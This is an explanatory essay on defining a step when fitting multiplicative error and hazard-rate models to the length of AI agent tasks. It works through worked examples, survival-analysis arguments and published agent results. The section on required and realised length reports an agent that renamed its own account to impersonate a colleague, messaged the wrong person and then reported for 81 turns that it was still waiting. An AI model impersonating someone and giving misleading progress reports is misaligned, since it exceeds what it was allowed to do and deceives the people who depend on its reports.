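# Defining a Step When Measuring the Length of AI Agent Tasks

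## Why an error model needs a unit of length

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. The model only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the text the model reads, carries out the commands it requests and returns the results. The commands use tools, such as a file editor, a terminal or a web search, to act on an environment, such as a folder of code, a website or a customer's account.

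Researchers studying the length of tasks an agent can finish often start from a simple error model. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a task takes n steps, the agent finishes the task with probability p^n. The formula does not define a step. A step could be a token, a command, a stage of the work or a minute of a programmer's time, and the choice affects both p and n.

### One bug fix, counted six ways

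Anthropic describes a short run in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then reads two files, the program and its tests. It edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a short message to the user, and the run ends.

| Unit | Length of the run | What goes into the count |
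|---|---|---|
| Turn (one call to the model and its reply) | 4 | three replies with tool requests, one closing message |
| Tool call | 5 | two test runs, two file reads, one edit |
| Environment action (a change to something outside the model) | 1 | the edit |
| Subgoal (an intermediate result the task needs) | about 3 | find the fault, repair it, confirm the repair |
| Token | probably thousands | code and test output the model reads, text it writes |
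| Minute of human work | probably under 15 | the time a skilled programmer would need |

The counts of subgoals, tokens and minutes are less exact than the others. The number of subgoals depends on who lists them. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) lists four for a comparable repair, fixing a program that sent too many database queries: identify the root cause, reduce the queries, keep the data intact and pass the tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* outlines almost the same job as the auth.ts fix in six steps, because it counts reading the error output and searching for the right files separately.

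A token count depends on whether it includes only the model's output or also its input. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation at every turn, so the model reads the same file repeatedly. For minutes, the nearest guide is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Experts sorted them by how long a professional would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. A fix as small as the one in auth.ts would presumably fall in the lowest band.

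Even "turn" has no fixed meaning. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI uses the word for everything from the user's request to the agent's final message, which may include hundreds of tool calls. By that definition, the auth.ts run is one turn long.

### The multiplicative model

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model with three assumptions. Every step has the same chance p of going right. The steps are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances at another. The agent never recovers from an error, so a single wrong step means the task fails. Under these assumptions, the probability that two steps both go right is p × p, and the probability that n steps all go right is p^n.

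Take p = 0.99. Ten steps succeed 90.4% of the time, and a hundred steps 36.6% of the time. To find the length at which success falls to some chosen level s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives H ≈ 69 steps. Raising the required success rate to s = 0.8 reduces H to about 22. If s stays at 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases H from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that small gains in accuracy per step, which look like stagnation on short tests, can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

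Some lengths, such as time, do not come in whole steps. For these, survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last before they fail) provides a continuous version of the model. Let h be the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next small unit of length, given no failure so far, divided by the size of that unit. If h is constant, a task of length L succeeds with probability exp(−h × L), which falls to 50% at L = ln(2)/h. When L is one step, the formula gives p = exp(−h), so p = 0.99 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.01005 per step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this version to test results from the research organisation METR, with length measured in minutes of human work, and interpreted the 50% point as a half-life like that of a radioactive isotope.

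All three assumptions fit real agents poorly. Sinha and colleagues had models do a deliberately dull task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and found that accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. This was partly because of the models' own earlier errors. When the experimenters planted more errors in the earlier turns, the models made more errors later, though models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. So errors were neither equally likely at every step nor independent of each other.

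Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task and compared three shapes of decline. The geometric curve p^n fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This is decent support for the formula as a summary, but Mittal also found that accuracy per step in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Some individual results also fit badly. On a task where the agent follows a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. Sixteen links are two lots of eight, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.87², or about 76%, but the actual rate was 13%.

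In February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's results by Gus Hamilton, Ord gave up the constant rate and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard falls with length. This need not conflict with the rising hazard in Mittal's data, because the two hazards are measured per different units. Mittal followed steps within runs, whereas the METR figures compare tasks of different length in human minutes. Such a comparison can also show a falling hazard merely because some tasks are harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord had raised in 2025. Agents fail the harder tasks early in the curve, so those that survive at great length are mostly the easier kind.

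The assumption of no recovery is the least realistic one for an agent that runs tests. If the edit to auth.ts had been wrong, the second test run would have exposed the mistake and the agent could have edited again. One can keep the formula by counting only fatal mistakes, those the agent never repairs. But then nobody can measure p from a single step, because whether a mistake was fatal depends on what came after it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right.

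### "99% reliable" per what?

Computer Weekly reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, illustrated the difficulty of planning with a model that has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps. By the formula, such a plan would succeed less than once in a billion billion tries. How worrying that is depends on what counts as a step, which the example doesn't specify. Yann LeCun, in arguing that errors must accumulate in language models, treats each token as a step. In the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, a step is one lookup and one addition, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 of them in a single turn.

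An agent that is "99% reliable per step" could have very different success rates on the auth.ts run, depending on what counts as a step. The rate is 99% if a step is an environment action, since the run contains one, and 95% if it is a tool call, since the run contains five. It is 90% if a step is a minute of human work and the job takes a person ten minutes. If a step is a token and the output is 2,000 tokens long, the agent succeeds about twice in a billion attempts.

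An unclear unit can also reverse a finding. Khanal and colleagues sorted 396 tasks by estimated human time (short tasks up to 5 minutes, medium 5 to 30, long 30 to 120, and a fourth group above that) and tested whether agents do worse on long tasks than the multiplicative model predicts. They took a long task to be about four times the length of a short one. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the model predicted 0.758^4, or 33%, on long ones. The observed figure was 22.2%, and they concluded that reliability decays faster than the model allows. In human minutes, however, a long task is 24 times the length of a short one if we compare the upper limits of the two groups. The prediction is then 0.758^24, or about 0.1%, which is far below the observed figure. Neither ratio is obviously right, so the conclusion that decay is "faster than geometric" holds only relative to a unit.

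### Required and realised length

Even with the unit fixed, n could count either the required length of a task, which is the number of steps it needs when nothing goes wrong, or the realised length, which is the number an agent took in a particular run, including retries and detours. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If each operation succeeds 99% of the time, the formula gives an 82% chance of success for twenty operations and 45% for eighty.

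One of the runs discussed shows the risk of measuring a task by its realised length. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, through the new name and the misdirected message. A plot of success against the number of actions would show this as a long task that the agent failed, although the task was short and the failure made the run long.

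Realised length also varies a good deal between agents and between attempts. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports averages on SWE-bench Verified of about 31 tool calls per task for GPT-5 and about 50 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt all 500 problems four times each. When the same model repeated the same problem, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest. In extreme cases, token use on one task differed between runs by a factor of 30. The attempts that used more tokens contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

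For prediction, then, n should be the required length. If the assumption of no recovery held strictly, an agent could not succeed after a mistake. Agents do succeed after detours that began with one, and every such run is evidence against the model. Required length is also hard to determine. Mittal could set it, because the designer of the hidden chain chooses the number of links. Khanal and colleagues estimated how many tool calls a correct solution to each task would take and compared that with what agents did. For an ordinary bug, nobody knows the required length until somebody has fixed the bug, and even then a different route might have been shorter.

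### What a unit has to do

A good unit should be countable before the run. Otherwise p^n can only describe past runs, and a user deciding whether to hand over a job needs a forecast.

The unit should also mean the same thing across tasks and agents, so that a value of p from one set of tasks carries over to another. Tool calls can fail this requirement. Khanal and colleagues found that document work that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software work of the same human length needs 15 to 25. An agent with 99% reliability per tool call would succeed on 92 to 96% of the document tasks and 78 to 86% of the software tasks. If the 99% were per human minute, the forecast would be 55 to 64% for both. Averaging over unlike cases does not help, because no single p describes the mixture. Mittal gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and a projected success rate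 of 0.42 on eight-step tasks, yet 0.61^8 is only about 0.02. The higher figure presumably comes from averaging the separate curves of many models and tasks, some of which barely decline.

Lastly, each unit should carry the same risk of failure, since the formula treats all steps as equally risky. In the auth.ts run, the edit is surely riskier than opening a file, though each is one tool call. This difference may average out if all tasks mix edits and reads in similar proportions, but it will mislead if long tasks are mostly reading. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to the original fault, which occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. This figure may overstate how risky the early steps are, because a run can continue long after it has gone wrong, like the one that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner, and the extra turns place the fault proportionally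 earlier in the run.

Defining a step as the amount of work that carries a 1% risk of failure for a given agent would be of little use. It would make all steps equally risky, so the multiplicative model would fit much better, but the only way to count the steps in a task would be to run the agent on it many times, and the count would change with the next agent.

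## How the choice of unit changes the fitted error rate

Suppose two researchers watch the same agent do the same tasks, but one counts tool calls as steps and the other counts subgoals, and they publish different error rates. The difference may be only a change of units, like miles and kilometres, or it may lead them to different forecasts for the next task.

### Regrouping small steps into large ones

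The difference is harmless if every large step holds the same number of small ones. Let p be the chance of getting a small step right, and let a large step consist of m small steps that must all go right. The large step then succeeds with probability P = p^m. A task of N large steps contains mN small ones, and

P^N = (p^m)^N = p^(mN)

so both counts give the same chance of finishing the task. Take an agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its tool calls, and suppose each subgoal needs five calls. A subgoal succeeds 0.99^5, or 95.1%, of the time. A task with 12 subgoals succeeds about 55% of the time, whether we multiply 12 subgoals at 0.951 or 60 tool calls at 0.99. The error rate has gone from 1% to 4.9% without any change in the agent.

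If each tool call has a 1% error rate and a subgoal takes five calls, the error rate per subgoal is 4.9%, slightly less than five times the rate per call, because a subgoal with two fatal mistakes fails only once. The hazard rate per subgoal is exactly five times the hazard rate per tool call. Since the task is a fifth as long in subgoals, the product of hazard rate and length, which determines the chance of success, stays the same. Ord relied on this property when measuring tasks in human minutes. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent has the same chance of finishing one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks.

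This arithmetic doesn't show which unit to use. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the law for "a chosen decomposition into N steps" and assumes that errors are independent within that decomposition.

### Two tasks, four units

Suppose an agent finishes Task A half the time. The task takes a skilled person 240 minutes and requires 12 subgoals, 60 tool calls and 30,000 tokens. If n is the task's length in one of these units and p is the agent's success rate per unit, then p^n = 0.5, so the error rate per unit is 1 − 0.5^(1/n). We can then use each rate to forecast Task B, which takes 480 minutes and requires 12 subgoals, 90 tool calls and 120,000 tokens.

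| Unit | Length of Task A | Error rate fitted to Task A | Length of Task B | Predicted success on Task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human minute | 240 | 0.29% | 480 | 25% |
| Subgoal | 12 | 5.6% | 12 | 50% |
| Tool call | 60 | 1.15% | 90 | 35% |
| Token | 30,000 | 0.0023% | 120,000 | 6% |

The predictions depend only on the ratio of Task B's length to Task A's in each unit. Task B is twice as long in minutes, so the prediction is 0.5², or 25%. It is four times as long in tokens, so the prediction is 0.5^4, or about 6%. The two tasks are the same length in subgoals, so the prediction is 50%.

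All four rates give 50% on Task A because we chose them to do so. They would also agree on any other task that has 20 minutes, 5 tool calls and 2,500 tokens per subgoal, as Task A does, so testing the agent on a hundred more such tasks would not distinguish them. We would need tasks with different ratios between the units to tell the rates apart.

Telling the units apart by their forecasts still takes a lot of data. Suppose the agent succeeds in seven of 20 attempts at Task B. This result is about 1,500 times more likely under the tool-call forecast than under the token forecast, which rules out tokens. But it is only 2.5 times more likely than under the subgoal forecast and 1.6 times more likely than under the forecast from human minutes. Task B might also be unusually easy or hard for reasons unrelated to length, and more attempts at it would not reveal this.

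Reliability engineers have long had this problem. *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (Duchesne and Lawless, 2000) gives the example of aircraft, whose use can be measured by age, flight hours or number of landings. If every plane in a fleet flew the same route, engineers could not tell from the failures whether flying or landing wears out the parts. They would need some planes on short routes and some on long ones. Both flying and landing might cause wear, and a model of agents could likewise add a hazard per token to a hazard per subgoal, though estimating two rates would require more varied tasks.

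In the benchmark by Khanal and colleagues, software tasks need roughly three times as many tool calls as document tasks that take a human the same time. If the human minute were the right unit, an agent should do about equally well on both. But on tasks of more than half an hour, DeepSeek V3 completed 93.9% of the document work and 74.7% of the software work, while Qwen3 30B completed 40.9% and 11.6%.

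Dividing the logarithms of the success rates converts such a gap into a ratio of lengths. For Qwen3 30B, ln(0.116)/ln(0.409) is about 2.4, so its success rate on the software tasks was what we would expect if they were 2.4 times as long. The median over all ten models is 2.8, which is much closer to the ratio in tool calls (about 3) than to the ratio in minutes (1). This is only modest evidence for using tool calls for this pair of domains, because Kimi K2.5 did almost equally well on both kinds of work and Mistral 24B did slightly better on software. Software may also be riskier per call, in which case the tool call would be the wrong unit too.

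Khanal and colleagues found that reliability decays faster than the multiplicative model allows. By the same calculation, this finding holds for Qwen3 30B only if long tasks have less than 5.4 times as many steps as short ones, and it reverses above that ratio.

### When steps do not grow in proportion to length

Tasks A and B differ irregularly. The distortion is more systematic if long tasks contain fewer steps per hour than short ones.

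Suppose the agent has a constant error rate per step, but we measure tasks by t, the hours a person needs, and the number of steps grows as a power of t, so that n = a × t^k. The success rate is then

p^n = p^(a × t^k) = exp(−c × t^k), where c = −a × ln(p)

This is a Weibull curve, which is standard in survival analysis, and k is its shape parameter. If k = 1, steps are proportional to hours and the curve is the exponential of the constant-hazard model. The hazard per hour is c × k × t^(k−1), which falls as t increases if k is below 1.

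Suppose the number of steps grows as the square root of task length (k = 0.5) and the agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. A four-hour task then has twice as many steps as a one-hour task, so the agent succeeds 0.5², or 25%, of the time. Assuming a constant hazard per hour would instead predict 0.5⁴, or 6%. The same assumption overestimates success on shorter tasks. A 15-minute task has half the steps of a one-hour task, so the agent succeeds 71% of the time, compared with a prediction of 84%. As task length increases from one hour to four, the hazard per hour halves, while the error rate per step stays the same.

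Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found shape parameters below 1 for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for humans. These fits led Ord to conclude that the hazard declines as a task goes on. But a constant error rate per step would also produce a shape of 0.6 if a task that takes a person ten times as long took the agent only four times as many steps. This could happen if, for example, long tasks involved a lot of reading that takes a person hours and an agent a few calls. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are so closely tied in these data that it is hardly possible to separate them, and writes of "task time/difficulty" as a single quantity.

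A shape above 1 is equally ambiguous. If doubling the human time more than doubled the number of steps, an agent with a constant error rate per step would appear to get worse as it went on. The choice of unit can also affect the shape when the relation between the units is not a power law. *Alternative time scales for systems with random usage* (Finkelstein, 2004) considers cars, whose life can be measured in years or in hours of driving, and shows that random variation in use can change the shape of the failure rate.

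### When tasks of the same length have different numbers of steps

So far, all tasks of a given length have had the same number of steps. Suppose instead that, of the tasks with the same measured length, half have 10 steps and half have 100, and that the agent gets each step right with probability 0.99. It finishes 90.4% of the 10-step tasks and 36.6% of the 100-step tasks, for an average of 63.5%.

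A researcher who knows only that the average task has 55 steps would solve p^55 = 0.635 and get an error rate of 0.82%, although the true rate is 1%. The estimate is too low because p^n flattens out as n grows. Shortening a task from 55 steps to 10 raises its success rate more than lengthening it from 55 to 100 lowers it. The agent therefore finishes 63.5% of an even mix of 10-step and 100-step tasks, but would finish only 57.5% if every task had 55 steps.

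The error grows with task length. The longer groups in the table below have the same mixture, but every task is two or four times as long.

| Steps in each half of the tasks | Mean steps | Actual success | Prediction from the 0.82% rate | Error rate fitted to this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 55 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 0.82% |
| 20 and 200 | 110 | 47.6% | 40.3% | 0.67% |
| 40 and 400 | 220 | 34.3% | 16.3% | 0.48% |

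The agent's error rate is 1% on every step of every task, but the fitted rate falls by more than 40% from the top row to the bottom, and the agent succeeds on the longest tasks twice as often as its results on the short ones would suggest. Half the tasks in the longest group have 400 steps. The agent fails nearly all of these, so almost all its successes in that group come from the other half.

Tasks with equal numbers of steps but different error rates per step also have this effect, and tasks that take people equally long differ widely in difficulty for AI agents.

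Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, reprinted from 1963) examined failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets. The pooled data seemed to show a failure rate that declined with time, but the rate for each plane was constant. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) discusses people released from prison, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This may be because individuals change. It may also be because some are reformed and others are not, each with a constant risk, and those at high risk soon return to prison and leave the group under observation.

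They give a formula for two such groups. If h1 and h2 are the hazard rates and π(x) is the share of those still at risk at time x who belong to the group with hazard h1, the observed hazard is

h(x) = π(x) × h1 + (1 − π(x)) × h2

Both hazards are constant, but π(x) changes as the riskier group drops out. In Vaupel and Yashin's example, 80% start in a group with a hazard of 0.06 and 20% in a group with a hazard of 0.01. The observed hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, when few of the riskier group remain.

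*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to time horizons, the human completion times at which agents are predicted to succeed with a given probability. Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less can arise from a collection of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same is true of the logistic curves that METR fits, provided they are not too steep. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than the shapes Hamilton found for the leading models. The falling hazard of those models could therefore come entirely from the mix of tasks.

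### When the agent repairs a mistake inside a step

The regrouping identity assumes that one wrong small step ruins the large step containing it. This assumption can fail when an agent checks its work.

Let e be the chance that a tool call contains a mistake, and r the chance that the agent repairs the mistake before the subgoal is finished. Only a share 1 − r of mistakes does lasting harm. If the mistakes are independent, a subgoal of m calls succeeds with probability

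P = (1 − e × (1 − r))^m

With e = 5%, r = 80% and five calls per subgoal, the probability P that a subgoal succeeds is 0.99^5, or 95.1%. A researcher who marks every call finds an error rate of 5% per call, while one who checks only finished subgoals finds 4.9% per subgoal. The two rates are almost identical, even though a subgoal contains five calls, because the agent corrects four in five mistakes before the subgoal is finished.

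Suppose both researchers now forecast a task with 12 subgoals and 60 calls. The rate per subgoal gives a 55% chance of success, which is correct. The rate per call gives 0.95^60, or under 5%. The two forecasts would agree if the rate per call counted only fatal mistakes. Larger steps automatically leave out mistakes the agent repaired, but they also hide how often it made them.

Neither error rate measures the extra tool calls that the repairs take. If the harness limits the number of tool calls, a run could end in failure even though the agent was repairing its mistakes successfully.

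Many mistakes also stay unrepaired for a while without ending the run. Wang and colleagues model this with three probabilities per step: that a clean run picks up an error, which they set at 3%, that an existing error causes failure, set at 5%, and that an existing error is repaired. If the agent never repairs errors, these values imply that only 11% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If it has a 50% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, 77% do, even though a clean run is just as likely to pick up an error.

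The hazard rate in this model changes during a run even though the three probabilities are constant. A run cannot fail on its first step, because it has to pick up an error first. Without repair, the hazard climbs from zero towards 3% per step. With a 50% chance of repair, it levels off at about 0.26%. A researcher who saw only the failures might conclude that the agent becomes more error-prone early in a run, when the hazard actually rises because errors take time to cause a failure.

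### What a falling hazard rate can show

A hazard that falls with human time therefore has several possible explanations. The agent may really become more reliable as it works, for example because it has come to understand the code. Long tasks may contain fewer steps per hour, or the tasks may vary in difficulty, with the agent failing early on the hard ones. Plotting success rates against task length cannot distinguish between these explanations, however many tasks there are.

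Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for a mixture of them. In the table of mixed tasks above, two runs at a task from the 55-step group both succeed 47.6% of the time, the same as the success rate of single runs in the 110-step group. If the hazard fell within each task, the tasks in the matching group would be more than twice as long, and if it rose, they would be less than twice as long.

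Zhao applied this test to METR's data, which include repeated runs, and it did not show a falling hazard for any model. It suggested a rising hazard for some of the strongest models, including all five with time horizons above 100 minutes in METR's first release of run data. The evidence in the later release is weaker. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models gave a clear result. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones.

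A further assumption, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao checked this on a chain of small calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. A 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the 24-step problems, but in 573 of 800 on the 48-step problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, tested on 48 and 96 steps, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96. Most of Qwen3-8B's loss seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens.

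So the risk of failure at a step can depend on the length of the whole task. The tasks in question were calculations, not agent tasks, and nobody has yet shown that the same happens in METR's tasks. But it is hard to rule out, because a single survival curve can be drawn through any results in which success falls with length. Such a curve treats each task as the beginning of the next longer one, whatever happened in the opening steps.

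Testing whether agents become more reliable as they go requires looking at errors within runs, as Zhao did for the 48-step problems. If the hazard never rose, the chance of reaching the end without error would be at least the square of the chance of reaching step 24. It was far lower, so for at least some problems the second half was riskier than the first. Mixing easy and hard tasks cannot explain this result, because the observed hazard falls as the hard tasks drop out.

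The decline in accuracy that Mittal found within runs is less clear-cut. Mittal also reports that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through and that agents rarely recover from it. If accuracy counts every step, including those after the first error, some of the decline may result from early errors rather than a growing chance of error at each step.

### What can be compared across studies

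This last problem is partly one of definition. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updates the running total correctly, even if the total was already wrong, but a hazard rate includes only runs that have not yet failed. Two studies could therefore report "accuracy per step" on the same lookups but measure different things.

The units vary just as much. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts an agent's thought, its action and the action's result as three steps, whereas the earlier work it builds on counts all three as one iteration. An error rate of 1% per iteration would be about 0.33% per step in the newer count, and a third of those steps are outputs of the environment, where the agent cannot make an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a step is one move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about transferring a stack of disks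 between pegs. The error rate, estimated from a random sample of moves, hardly changed as disks were added. The move is therefore an excellent unit for the puzzle, but its error rate has no meaning for tool calls in a bug fix.

Comparing error rates measured in different units can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one study reports a 1% error rate per tool call and another reports 3% per subgoal for a different agent. On a task with 12 subgoals and 60 tool calls, the first agent would succeed 55% of the time and the second 69%. If the 12 subgoals took only 20 tool calls, the first would succeed 82% of the time and the second still 69%. The first agent does better only when a task takes fewer than about three tool calls per subgoal, and that ratio can't be worked out from either error rate.

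Success rates on the same tasks are comparable without any conversion if the scoring and limits are also the same. Khanal and colleagues, for example, gave each run a budget of 120,000 input tokens and stopped agents that made the same tool call three times within six steps. An agent that would eventually have escaped such a loop could score higher in a test without that rule.

Success rates on the same task also let us compare two agents' hazards without choosing a unit. If one agent succeeds 50% of the time and another 71%, the weaker agent has about twice the hazard, whether per minute, per subgoal or per token, because the length of the task cancels out in the ratio ln(0.50)/ln(0.71). This works only if both agents are assigned the same length, so it has to be the length the task requires rather than the length of each agent's own run. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B average about 31 and 50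 tool calls on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose both had solved exactly half the tasks. Fitting each to its own call count would give error rates of about 2.2% and 1.4% per call, so Qwen3-Coder-480B would look more reliable because it took more calls to achieve the same result.

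## Tokens as steps

The best-known use of the multiplicative model treats each token as a step. In a 2023 lecture, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models "doomed" because they write one token after another.

The slides, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, picture all possible sequences of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the text out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

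P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

This is the multiplicative model with p = 1 − e. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He used the same formula in a later lecture, also titled *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024).

If e is the chance of an error at each token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every ln(2)/e tokens. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), a post on Stanford University's computer science site, gives this half-life as about 70 tokens if e is 1% and 700 if e is 0.1%. Those lengths are roughly a short paragraph and a page of text.

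Models now work on much longer tasks. In a test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 carried out 2,100 steps in one turn. If each step took one token, the per-token error rate e could be at most about 0.03% for the model to complete all the steps even half the time. If each step took ten tokens, the limit would be about 0.003%.

Such lengths rule out an error rate of 1% per token, but they don't refute the formula, because we can choose e to fit any success rate at a single length. To test the formula, we have to measure how the success rate changes with length.

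The formula also implies that halving e doubles the length a model can manage. Razied, a defender of LeCun quoted in the blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, found this discouraging, since halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat". Sinha and colleagues found the same implication encouraging.

### What a token count offers

Tokens are easy to count. Every language model produces them, and harnesses usually log them automatically, often because providers charge by the token. Unlike a list of subgoals, the count does not depend on who makes it.

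The token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which differs between model families. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a program into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts the same program into 1,250. If each model writes the program correctly 90% of the time, their error rates would be 0.0105% and 0.0084% per token, so the second would look 20% less error-prone. A fixed conversion factor may not correct for this, because the ratio between two tokenizers' counts can differ between English and Hindi, or between prose and code.

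### When a token is wrong

A token is rarely right or wrong by itself. In the auth.ts repair, the model might call a variable "user" or "account", and either works if later lines use the same name. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, points out that many token sequences can satisfy the same specification, so it makes more sense to judge code by whether it passes its tests than by whether it exactly matches one solution.

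LeCun's definition allows for this, because the smaller tree can contain many correct answers. A token is an error only if no correct answer begins with the text so far. But this makes errors hard to recognise. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, notices the mistake and gives 408 as its final answer. If we grade only the final answer, writing 398 was not an error. Hardly anything the model writes before its final answer would be, because a correction could always follow. If we require every sentence to be true, writing 398 was an error and the correction came too late. The value of e therefore depends on how we grade the whole text.

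The bluntest reply to LeCun in the discussion of *Contra LeCun* relies on such corrections. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the point to the writer Gwern. A model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer, whereas under LeCun's formula it can only rise. For tasks graded on the final answer, this objection seems decisive against the formula as stated.

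Razied's second argument does not need the formula. A model trained to imitate human text continues its own output as if a human had written it. If it wrongly writes in a chess commentary that the queen was captured, it will build on the mistake and drift further from anything in its training data. The discussion includes a proof that, as the model's text gets longer, its probability under the distribution of human writing falls exponentially relative to that of typical human text. But, as the post's author replied, a text can be very improbable as a whole even when every sentence in it makes sense.

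Razied thought that a huge collection of models' own mistakes, with corrections, would cure the drift, but that nobody could ever assemble one. Developers have since found a partial substitute. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe training in which a model produces many outputs, people or automatic checks rate them, and the model learns to favour the good ones. A computer can check programs and mathematical proofs. Models trained this way practise continuing from their own mistakes. Some drift remains. Sinha and colleagues used planted errors to show it in models that answer without long reasoning.

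LeCun has also qualified the argument. In a 2024 interview, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. His September 2025 slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, add "assuming independence of errors" to the formula.

Independence may be the wrong assumption to worry about. Let h_t be the chance that token t takes the text out of the tree of correct answers, given that it was still inside. However strongly the tokens depend on each other,

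P(correct) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

LeCun's formula follows if the hazard h_t equals e at every position. The disagreement is about whether the hazard stays constant. If it falls fast enough as the text gets longer, the probability of success levels off above zero.

### Reasoning tokens

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and use part of it to check their work. In the same 2024 interview, LeCun noted that a language model uses a constant amount of computation on each token, so the computation behind an answer is proportional to the number of tokens. Writing more therefore gives a model more computation for getting the answer right, as well as more chances to fail.

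Suppose a model can answer quickly or check its work, with these invented results:

| | Quick answer | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1,000 tokens, 80% correct | 2,000 tokens, 90% correct |
| Hard problem | 8,000 tokens, 30% correct | 16,000 tokens, 50% correct |

From 80% success at 1,000 tokens, the multiplicative model predicts 64% at 2,000, but the actual figure is 90%. Yet the longest answers in the table succeed less often than the shortest, because the AI model writes more on hard problems. A researcher who pooled all four results would find that success falls with length and might recommend shorter reasoning, which would lower success on both problems.

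Long outputs can also be a sign that the model is struggling. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, errors were more common in unusually long replies, but it is unclear whether the length caused the errors or the model wrote more because it was already confused.

Repeated sampling gives more direct evidence that extra tokens can help. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model attempted each problem several times and its most common answer was used. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose by 17.9 percentage points. Uniform, independent errors could still be consistent with this gain, though Arbuzov and colleagues argue otherwise. Suppose errors compound exactly as LeCun described, so that each attempt is right only 40% of the time. The right answer will still usually be the most common one if the wrong attempts end in many different answers.

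Reasoning tokens are a problem for an error model because a task has no clear required number of them, and a user can often change how many the model produces by asking for more or less effort.

### The two-rate model

Perhaps only some tokens are real chances to fail. Arbuzov and colleagues divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, with a high error rate, and the rest, with a low one:

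P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

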